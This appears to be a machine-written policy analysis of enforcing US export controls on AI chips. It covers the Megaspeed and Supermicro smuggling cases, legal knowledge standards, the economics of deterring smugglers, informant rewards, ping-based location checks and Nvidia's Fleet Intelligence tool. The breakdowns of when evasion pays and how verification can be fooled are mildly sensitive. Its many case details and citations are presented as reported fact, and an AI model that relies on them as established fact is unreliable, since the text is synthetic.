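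Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until late November 2026, about 18 months after the request. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is investigating internally.

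Nvidia says the government never sent it an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a firm that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. If so, Nvidia gave up a customer worth billions of dollars without being ordered to, while suppliers that knew less could keep selling. Investigators may not have wanted a letter to alert Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every such letter since January 2025, which would show how often BIS uses one of its quickest tools.

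Jensen Huang, reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December. He said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Later that day he conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, but did not say that Megaspeed was involved, according to The Irish Times. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee in public, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

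According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, Huang could not say what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said Huang had often named Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as the decision maker. None of this shows that Nvidia broke the law. Whether it did depends largely on what it knew.

### What a seller has to know

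A firm that lawfully sells servers to a Malaysian buyer is generally liable for their later diversion to China only if it had "knowledge". Knowledge includes awareness that diversion is highly probable, which the authorities can infer if the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. This standard is lower than belief, so Huang's assurance that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it "believed" was diverting them would not be a complete defence.

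BIS adopted this definition of knowledge in 1996, and American anti-bribery law has used the same standard since 1988, according to Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*. They describe a bribery case in which circumstantial evidence helped establish such knowledge. The defendant knew that corruption was widespread in the country and in privatisations like the one he was investing in. He also knew of press reports about his partner's past, and he had put shell companies between himself and his partner. Prosecutors could build a similar case against a chip seller that had read about smuggling through a country and then filled an unusually large order from a new company there.

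The law does not define how high a "high probability" is, and this can reward a seller for not checking. Suppose a server maker would earn $1 million on a $10 million order, but sees a 30% chance that the buyer will send the machines to China. A proper check would cost $50,000 and reveal the truth. Checking has an expected cost of $350,000, which is the $50,000 plus a 30% chance of losing the $1 million profit. If the maker doesn't check, it risks a $20 million fine, but only if the buyer diverts the servers and the authorities both discover the diversion and prove knowledge. Not checking is cheaper if the authorities would do both in fewer than about 6% of diversions. Even if they discover a quarter of all diversions, they would have to prove knowledge in nearly a quarter of those cases to make the check worthwhile.

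BIS has tried to make knowledge easier to prove by publishing warning signs. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 for AI chips, including a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers it is buying. The guidance also tells exporters that they may not "self-blind".

The Supermicro case shows that sellers and officials can disagree about what counts as a warning sign. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer of the $2.5 billion of servers as OBON, a Bangkok company, though prosecutors have not named it. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space the servers needed, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth in a friendly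 country are not a red flag. It could also point out that BIS published its list of red flags on 13 May 2025, about when the $510 million of shipments ended.

A stricter standard would leave sellers less room to argue that they didn't know. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test, under which a seller could be liable for failing to realise what a sensible firm would have realised. BIS's definition of knowledge in force in August 2026 still used the old wording on disregarding and avoiding facts.

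The November 2026 rule on remote access goes further than guidance. Holland & Knight reads it as requiring sellers to ask, and BIS presumes knowledge when a data centre won't answer. In the example, BIS would no longer have to prove what the seller knew. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, not asking would bring an expected fine of $1.5 million, compared with $350,000 for asking. Jones Day notes that the seller must also tell the buyer that the buyer will need a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. This makes it harder for the buyer to plead ignorance.

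The presumption applies to renting out computing power. If a buyer instead intends to ship the servers to China, the older standard still applies to the seller, although checks on a data centre's customers would probably reveal if the data centre didn't exist. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries does more to prevent smuggling, because BIS now examines most buyers there itself.

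BIS could also hold exporters liable regardless of what they knew. The suspended affiliates rule would do this for sales to companies half-owned by listed firms, though BIS might reduce the penalty for an exporter that didn't know who owned its customer, according to Mondaq. Strict liability gives sellers a strong reason to check who owns their customers, but it also punishes a careful exporter whose customer lied convincingly.

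### The chance of detection needed

Evasion pays when the likely profit exceeds the likely losses, as in Becker's model. The table shows the chance of being caught at which smuggling one B300 server breaks even, at the Chinese prices of April 2026 ($1 million) and November 2026 ($3 million). The server costs about $550,000 in the United States. The first three rows cover sellers who receive the Chinese price, and the last covers a manufacturer that earns an illustrative 10% margin on an ordinary sale.

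| Seller and outcome if caught | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company loses the server and pays no fine | 45% | 82% |
| Solvent trader loses the server and pays the maximum fine | 21% | 60% |
| Solvent trader keeps the proceeds and pays the maximum fine | 41% | Evasion always pays |
| Manufacturer keeps its ordinary profit and pays the maximum fine | 5% | 5% |

At the November price, a trader would still make $1.35 million per server even if BIS caught every delivery and imposed the maximum fine of $1.1 million. Criminal courts can make offenders forfeit the proceeds, which puts the trader back in the second row if they can still seize the money. The November figures may also be too high, since many of the advertised servers may not exist. But some dealers are certainly making money. 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми* reports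 that one trader in China told the New York Post that people he knew in the business had made about $15 million a month. That is the gross profit on about six servers at the November price.

The chance of being caught is uncertain. Epoch AI based its 25% figure partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gave a range of 10% to 80%. The figure is also the chance that a scheme is ever discovered, which may happen long after the chips arrive.

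Criminal charges are another measure of the risk smugglers face. By the end of 2025, American prosecutors had brought three cases from Epoch AI's list, against people linked to Hao Global, Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions. These cases covered about 3,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered. The Supermicro charges later raised the share to about 22%, but a smuggler weighing the risk in 2025 would have seen the 0.5% figure, which is far below every threshold in the table.

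Two cases suggest how much smuggling the authorities can stop. In Taiwan, 74 of the 130 servers in the indictment reached China. If the smugglers lost the other 56, they would have roughly broken even before any fine at April prices, making $33.3 million on the deliveries and losing $30.8 million on the rest. At November prices they would have made about $150 million. According to Mahadik's *Jensen Huang controversy*, the Hao Global network handled at least $160 million of chips, but the plea deal refers to only 1,776 H100s thought to have reached China. At $25,000 each, those would be worth $44 million, a little over a quarter of the total, though investigators may not have traced the rest.

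These are cases that the authorities solved, so the interception rate across the whole trade must be lower. At April prices, a shell company would probably have made money on average. By November, it could have lost four out of five servers and still broken even.

Prison could change this, but only for people whom the authorities can arrest. Suppose an organiser buys 100 servers and would make $45 million in April, with a 10% chance of losing the servers and going to prison. Prison deters the organiser only if it seems as bad as losing another $350 million. Many people would feel that way about 20 years in prison, and American residents such as those charged in Texas have reason to fear it. A broker in a country that won't extradite can ignore that threat, and dealers in China don't risk prison there because selling restricted chips is legal.

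The calculation is different for a listed firm. A manufacturer that sold $2.5 billion of servers at a 10% margin would make $250 million. Supermicro's shares fell about 12% in after-hours trading on the news of the arrests, and the same fall at a company worth an illustrative $20 billion would cost shareholders $2.4 billion. Even without a fine, shareholders would lose on average if the chance of discovery were above about 10%. With the maximum fine of $5 billion, that threshold would fall to about 3%.

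People at a company may decide to evade export controls without its approval. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants deceived the company's compliance staff. If so, the people who decided to take the risk faced prison, while shareholders, who had no say, lost money when the share price fell. Fines on a company deter this kind of scheme only if they lead it to supervise its sales staff better.

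Deterring firms with high profit margins takes a higher chance of detection than deterring server makers. If half of Applied Materials' $126 million in forbidden sales was profit, the maximum fine of $252 million deters such sales only if the chance of paying it is above 25%. The fine also came about four years after most of the shipments. At a 10% annual cost of capital, that delay cuts the fine's value at the time of sale to about $172 million and raises the threshold to 37%. Cadence paid about three times what it earned from its forbidden sales, and since another copy of its software costs almost nothing to produce, its threshold was about 32%. These figures ignore lost customers and legal costs. The pending bill to double the maximum fine would halve the threshold for such firms, since they keep the proceeds, but it would not deter a shell company that pays no fine.

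### BIS's capacity and rewards for informants

BIS's budget was about $191 million in the 2025 financial year and about $235 million in 2026, which covers licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. The extra $215 million that Kessler defended in July would nearly double the 2026 budget. The Applied Materials settlement was larger than that year's budget, but fines go to the Treasury, so BIS cannot use them to hire investigators.

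The agency is thinly staffed where much of the diversion happens. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that imports billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Inspectors can also be misled. Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who was checking on servers that had already gone to China.

BIS can act faster than the courts by stopping a supplier's shipments. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Supermicro's deliveries to the Southeast Asian buyer long before prosecutors announced charges. A hold immediately cuts off a smuggler's future supply, even if the smuggler is a shell company with little money. But it can also cut off an innocent customer without a trial.

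Private firms help detect evasion. The Israeli security company Lava found 32 B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, though it couldn't say where they were. Nvidia has been vetting its Asian customers again, sending staff to data centres to check contracts and interview users. Soha's *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm* cites a Financial Times report that more than half of those customers lost their permission to buy, though they can reapply, and that the Commerce Department is involved. Industry sources told the Financial Times that the vetting had caused a severe shortage in China, where even low-end chips had sold out.

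This is the best evidence so far that enforcement can reduce the supply of smuggled chips. The jump in B300 prices between April and November also suggests this. But it came from a supplier, Nvidia, refusing to sell, mostly under threat of new laws. If that pressure eases while Chinese buyers are still offering several times the American price, the reward for evading the vetting will be larger than before.

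Another way to raise the chance of detection is to pay people who know about a scheme to report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in April 2025, would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines in large export cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, already pays rewards in the same range.

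Rewards for reporting should be most effective against large schemes, because these need many participants. If ten people know about a scheme and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With 20 people it is about 64%. An organiser can pay people to keep quiet, but this adds to the cost of every shipment.

An informant's reward depends on someone being able to pay the fine. If BIS imposed the maximum fine on a solvent company for $510 million of diverted servers, an informant could receive between $102 million and $306 million. An informant inside a shell company might receive nothing, even though fines deter shell companies least. Paying informants a share of the value of seized goods would solve this. In the Taiwanese case, ten per cent of the value of the 56 servers that did not reach China would be about $3 million.

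Compliant firms may worry that employees will go straight to BIS for a reward instead of reporting problems internally, in which case the firm would lose its chance to disclose a violation voluntarily. The government could reduce this risk by also rewarding employees who tell their company first, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does.

### What compliant firms bear

When a smuggler goes unpunished, the chip designer loses little, because it received the ordinary price for the chip and, in a shortage, would have sold it to someone else anyway. The cost falls on competitors further down the supply chain. A server maker that refused a suspicious $2.5 billion order would have given up about $250 million at a 10% margin, and if nobody caught the firm that accepted it, the refusal would have looked like a mistake. Nvidia's vetting reduces this disadvantage, because a customer that Nvidia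 has blocked should not be able to turn to a less careful server maker.

Lawful buyers also wait longer. If smugglers took about 280,000 chips in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, cloud companies that followed the rules had that many fewer to buy. Some now have to guard their machines. 24 Chasa, citing the New York Post, reports that cargo thefts in California rose 29% this year to $356 million, mostly because of stolen Nvidia hardware. A server that costs $550,000 might fetch $3 million abroad, which gives thieves more reason to steal it.

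The largest burden from evasion may be the rules it leads to. An operator in Johor that has never resold a chip must now wait for a licence because of the risk of diversion in Malaysia. American firms there avoid the wait, but National Law Review explains that their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the product, the quantity and the ultimate parent of everyone involved. Compliant firms bear these burdens on every sale, whether or not the authorities catch the smugglers who prompted the rules.

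## Whether a certificate can be checked at a bearable cost

BIS could lift some of that burden from firms that can prove their chips are still where they should be. Certification would reward honest firms if true claims are cheap to prove and BIS catches enough false ones.

Raising the cost of proof can also raise the share of false certificates that BIS has to catch. In the earlier example, a producer profited from falsely certifying a $5,000 security feature if the chance of discovery was below about 8%. Suppose that proving the claim costs an honest producer another $3,000 per chip, while a dishonest one invents its test results for almost nothing. Lying then saves about $8,000 per chip, and BIS has to catch about 13% of false certificates to make it unprofitable.

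Most proposals start with a claim about location, which the Chip Security Act would make exporters verify.

### What a reply time proves

An internet connection can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Engineers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification.

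No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds from a chip registered in nearby Johor. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the signal covered at most 600 km and the chip is within 300 km of the server. Sanya, the nearest large Chinese city, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. Using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, would raise the limit to 450 km, which still rules out China.

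The check can't show that the chip is in Johor, because Singapore and part of Indonesia are also within 300 km. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concedes that the method is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls.

Cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delays, so a chip at its declared location usually appears farther away than it is. If the reply from Johor took 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km, including southern China, so the check could not rule out that it was there. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an unexpectedly wide area is itself suspicious and that the company should alert the authorities when it finds one.

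Distance from the border also matters. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so only a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds could show that a chip there is not in China, and the server would have to be very close to the data centre. This is one reason *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends dense networks of servers near countries where diversion is likely. It also recommends a central register of where each chip belongs, because a capable opponent could distort the timings or compromise a trusted server.

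Even a perfect location check would miss rented computing, which supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*.

### When a chip does not answer

A chip can reply only if it is switched on and connected. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that many data centres have little or no outside internet access, some deliberately, and that the largest cloud firms rarely run all their chips at once. It concludes that a missing signal is not reliable evidence of diversion.

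A chip's failure to report is still a warning sign, because leaving chips idle is expensive. If an H100 could earn $2 an hour, its owner gives up about $17,500 in income by leaving it idle for a year. Most honest owners will therefore soon have their chips running and reporting, while a smuggler's chips may never report.

Suppose smugglers have taken 2% of a group of chips and all of those chips go silent, while 5% of the remaining chips are silent in any month for innocent reasons. About 29% of the silent chips would then be smuggled ones. If only 0.5% of the honest chips stay silent for three months, smuggled chips make up about 80% of those silent that long. Three months of silence is not enough evidence to punish anyone, but it is a good reason to ask the owner for other proof.

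Breakdowns are rare, which limits how many chips an owner can plausibly report as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips should lose about 45 a year, so one that reports 500 broken chips would need to explain the difference.

The check also can't cover chips in transit or in a warehouse, where much of the diversion happens. In 2025 US authorities were secretly putting trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reuters findings quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A cheaper remedy would be to require every chip to send its first reply within, say, 60 days of delivery. A shipment that went straight to China would then show up as a block of chips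 that never came online.

Data centres that have to stay offline need a different check. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce accept periodic on-site audits instead.

### Two comparisons of the options

*Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, October 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five kinds of check: site inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS and ping-based methods. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only site inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026).

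Avellar and Grunewald's paper, which the think tank IAPS first published in August 2026, covers more ground. It looks for checks that could be working within about a year, and includes checks on who buys chips and what they do with them. Its ratings differ from CSET's in places:

| Check | Avellar and Grunewald's rating of effectiveness | Meets all four CSET tests |
|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Yes |
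| Inspecting the site | High | Yes |
| Having owners send in randomly chosen chips | High | No |
| Inspecting by video | Medium | No |
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Not compared |
| Checking who owns the customer | Medium | Not compared |
| Auditing what cloud firms rent out | Medium | Not compared |

The main disagreement is over having owners send in chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, too little time to bring them back from China unnoticed. CSET's researchers thought mail-in checks were not secure enough. The two groups probably disagree about whether embassy staff could recognise a substitute chip. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that risk and propose training staff to reduce it.

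Returns are also better at exposing operators that have sold most of their chips than those that have sold a few. If an operator has moved 10% of its 1,000 chips, a request for 20 chips has an 88% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. But 20 chips is more than four times what a site that size would normally replace in a year. Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add little to normal replacements, which would mean requesting only one chip every year or two. A one-chip request would have only a 10% chance of exposing this operator, though it would expose one that had sold nearly all its chips.

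The case for ping-based checks is strong on cost. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at less than $1 million and the network of trusted servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSIS gives the same figures, for 100 to 500 servers, but it is probably repeating the same estimate, since Avellar and Grunewald take theirs from the earlier IAPS study.

At the top of that range, the first year would cost up to $13.50 per chip if producers exported a million chips. That is far less than the $250 per chip that Burga's certificate justified spending in the earlier example, so the check would be worth adding. But a small designer that exported 10,000 chips a year and had to run its own servers would pay $250 to $1,250 per chip every year. BIS could avoid giving Nvidia this cost advantage by letting designers share a network.

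These estimates leave out the work of following up alerts. Suppose 20,000 of the million chips, spread across 200 sites, stop reporting for three months, and a site visit costs $20,000. Visiting each site once would cost $4 million. BIS had one export control officer in Southeast Asia in 2025, who would need about four years to make those visits at one site a week.

Regular inspections alone would cost far more than that. CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of circumstances, and site inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks, though the simulation could compare only the cases its designers included. CSET concludes on its *Export Controls* page that the best arrangement would probably be a ping-based system supplemented by a small number of inspections.

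Avellar and Grunewald reach a similar conclusion. They would use reply times as a first warning, video to investigate odd results, and site visits for risky exports or unexplained gaps. They think BIS would be short of resources even with the budget increase the administration has requested, so they would have exporters and independent auditors accredited by BIS do some of the checking. No such accreditation system exists yet.

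Auditors would also need an incentive to be strict, because an operator that chooses and pays its auditor will prefer a lenient one. BIS could apply to auditors the independence rules it already has for the laboratories that test H200s.

CSET's researchers would let companies use any method that met their four tests. The Chip Security Act would be more lenient because it would accept inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, and the researchers found that inventory software was not secure enough. If the cheapest option that Commerce accepts is also the easiest to falsify, careful operators will pay more for a better check without getting any added benefit.

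### Inspections, documents and samples

An inspection can reveal things that a timing signal can't, such as an empty building or an implausible customer list. But inspectors can be fooled too. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the machines run, and add that a powered-on chip's cryptographic signature is stronger evidence than a serial number on a label. An inspector with a laptop could therefore combine both of CSET's approved methods in one visit.

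Inspections also tend to confirm what the owner has declared. In the late 1980s, international nuclear inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites and missed its secret weapons programme. After that, their agency began to consider everything it knew about a country. Chip inspectors could similarly compare a site's inventory with import records, electricity use and the owner's orders elsewhere.

Company statements are the cheapest and weakest check. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that servers found in a Shanghai data centre had originally gone to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's paperwork may have been in order. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing documents would work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, and that its most practical use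 is to show whether American companies and their subsidiaries sell directly to forbidden customers.

Deeper ownership checks do better because a buyer with hidden Chinese owners has to leave traces in company registers. But these checks work only before the sale, so a customer can pass every one and resell its servers a few months later.

Laboratory sampling gives good evidence of what a shipment contains, but it can't show where the chips go after they leave the laboratory, which is what matters in most smuggling.

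### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines several of these checks. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on The Register, reports that each of Nvidia's data-centre chips contains a digital certificate from the factory. The software collects the chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data with that certificate and sends it to a server run by Nvidia.

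Nvidia originally planned the location feature as an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Since 30 November 2026, Nvidia has said it will require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. It also says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

The tool covers about 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. The new requirement will increase coverage, but it leaves out universities, ordinary companies and the resellers through which many smuggled servers pass. A neocloud that exists only on paper will find it harder to pass as real, because its chips will have to report from a physical location.

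An honest neocloud loses little by installing free software. Nvidia's incentives are less clear, because it would be looking for evidence that its own customers are smuggling. During a shortage, it can sell a dropped customer's chips to someone else, so strictness costs it almost nothing. If supply catches up with demand, each suspicious gap in the data will cost Nvidia money to investigate, and perhaps more in lost sales if it drops the customer. BIS could reduce this problem by receiving the signed data directly instead of waiting for an audit.

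Nvidia's tool resembles the inventory software that CSET's researchers rejected if it relies mainly on the inventory data that customers' machines send, but it is closer to the method they favoured if it relies on the timing of chips' signed replies to well-placed servers. Nvidia could clarify this by publishing how many servers it uses, where they are and how often chips have to answer.

### Hardware still in development

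All of these checks assume that a reply comes from the chip being checked. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the secret key identifying a chip could be vulnerable to someone with physical access to it. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but these can't show whether it would work on a whole country's chips. If it confused one chip in 10,000, BIS would get about 100 false alarms each time it checked a million chips.

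Stronger protection would have to be designed into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The least mature are those an international agreement would need most, such as meters that count a chip's calculations and locks that enforce a limit.

The main obstacle is developing and deploying the on-chip mechanisms, not finding space for them. One design would scatter small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But nobody has built a working prototype of these mechanisms, according to an assessment that Ansari cites. Another estimate in the paper is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take four more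 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how much calculation it does, and adapting them would be much quicker. Ansari considers this approach the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to police users. It could still suit cooperative cloud firms that want a cheap way to show they are following the rules.

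*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists other unsolved problems. The protection may have to withstand attacks by a government laboratory, keep the owner's data private and work in many kinds of computer cluster. Its cost and effect on the chip's operation are also uncertain.

Ansari argues for a lower standard than tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors use seals that anyone can break, but not without leaving a trace, and chips could work the same way. This would suit an operator in Johor that expects an inspector and wants to buy more chips next year. It would do much less about a chip already in Shenzhen, where no inspector will ever look at the seal. Tamper evidence therefore strengthens a certificate for firms that could lose a licence, but only resistance to tampering would make a smuggled chip less useful.

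### Whether buyers will turn to rivals

The largest cost of built-in checks could be lost sales. CSIS warns that buyers may see American chips as instruments of American law and move to suppliers that seem more neutral. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly argues that partner countries might come to see Chinese technology as more reliable and private.

CSIS compares chips with the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have dropped or reconsidered purchases, partly because they worried about American control through the aircraft's software. They also cited rising costs and a wish for independence, so it is unclear how much the software mattered. The comparison fits chips that stop working without permission better than chips that only report their location, because a buyer who fears that Washington could ground its aircraft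 should also fear that it could disable its chips. A location check can't restrict what a chip does, though it may still lead to the owner losing future supplies.

In July 2025, weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American experts' claims that the H20 could reveal its location or let someone disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. Days later, Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that US officials were discussing software or physical changes to improve tracking.

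The summons shows that talk of tracking can hurt a producer even if, like Nvidia, it has not built tracking into its chips. This weakens the argument that refusing to build it in protects sales. Beijing was also pressing its companies to buy Chinese chips and later held back H200s, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai gives a view from the buyer's side, describing exporters that ask customers to prove where their money comes from and warning of monitoring throughout a chip's life.

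The buyers who matter for easier access are in places like Malaysia and Brazil, and they have few alternatives. Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers in China. CSIS suggests that chip designers in Europe and Israel could present themselves as neutral, but most would need TSMC to make an advanced chip, which would put them under American rules too. These limits may not last, and a customer that resents tracking could buy American chips now and switch when Huawei or another supplier has chips to spare.

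Security is a more lasting objection, because a chip that regularly contacts an outside server gives attackers another target. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) treats the proposed mechanisms themselves as a new security risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a ping-based check reveals only a chip's approximate region and can't show what the chip is computing. It also notes that chip companies already collect more intrusive data.

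That defence applies better to a bare location check than to Fleet Intelligence, which also collects power use, temperature and configuration. Customers have more reason to distrust the tool Nvidia will require than the one supporters of the Chip Security Act describe. If BIS wants to limit the loss of foreign sales, it could accept a version that sends only the signed reply and the time it took.

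### What faster approval would be worth

Buyers have more reason to accept a check if it gets them chips sooner. Malaysian companies now need a licence, and Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Many buyers there must choose between a chip that reports its location and no chip.

Suppose verification would cut the wait for a licence decision from six months to one. At $2 an hour, five more months of rental would bring a cloud firm about $7,300 per chip before running costs, hundreds of times what the check costs. A buyer in India, which is not on BIS's new list, would get no such benefit, so nothing would offset any distrust of the feature. A producer that puts the feature in every chip therefore gains customers in one country and may lose some in another.

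The Center for AI Safety Action Fund thinks verification would increase American exports overall, because without it BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which help Chinese rivals, and more approvals, which help smugglers. CSIS has doubts about compulsory tracking, but it also wants simpler terms for firms that volunteer for checks. The two organizations disagree more about whether checks should be compulsory than about whether to reward firms that accept them.

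Location checks could also reduce the need to keep adding countries to the list. In ChinaTalk, McGuire expects smugglers to move from Malaysia to a country like Nepal or Bhutan. A licence requirement for five countries would not cover the new route until BIS added that country, but the chip's reply time would reveal the diversion wherever the producer had enough servers nearby.

BIS offered part of this bargain under the AI Diffusion Rule, which required companies seeking one kind of approved status to be able to verify that their chips had not left the country. Burga notes that BIS named delay-based checks as a way to do this. The offer ended when the rule did, and the November 2026 rule has no faster route for verified chips.

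In the meantime, honest sellers face extra checks. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed proper screening now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approved.
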